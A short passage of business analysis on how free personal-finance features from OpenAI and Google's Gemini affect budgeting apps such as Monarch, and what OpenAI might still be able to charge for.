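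These launches make OpenAI less likely to dominate personal finance, but they don't make budgeting apps any safer. Monarch loses the same revenue whether a customer leaves for Gemini or ChatGPT. With at least two large companies offering the basic service for free, OpenAI would also find it hard to start charging for Finances. It would have a better chance of charging for something the others lack, such as advice from a licensed professional or an agent that can safely move money.
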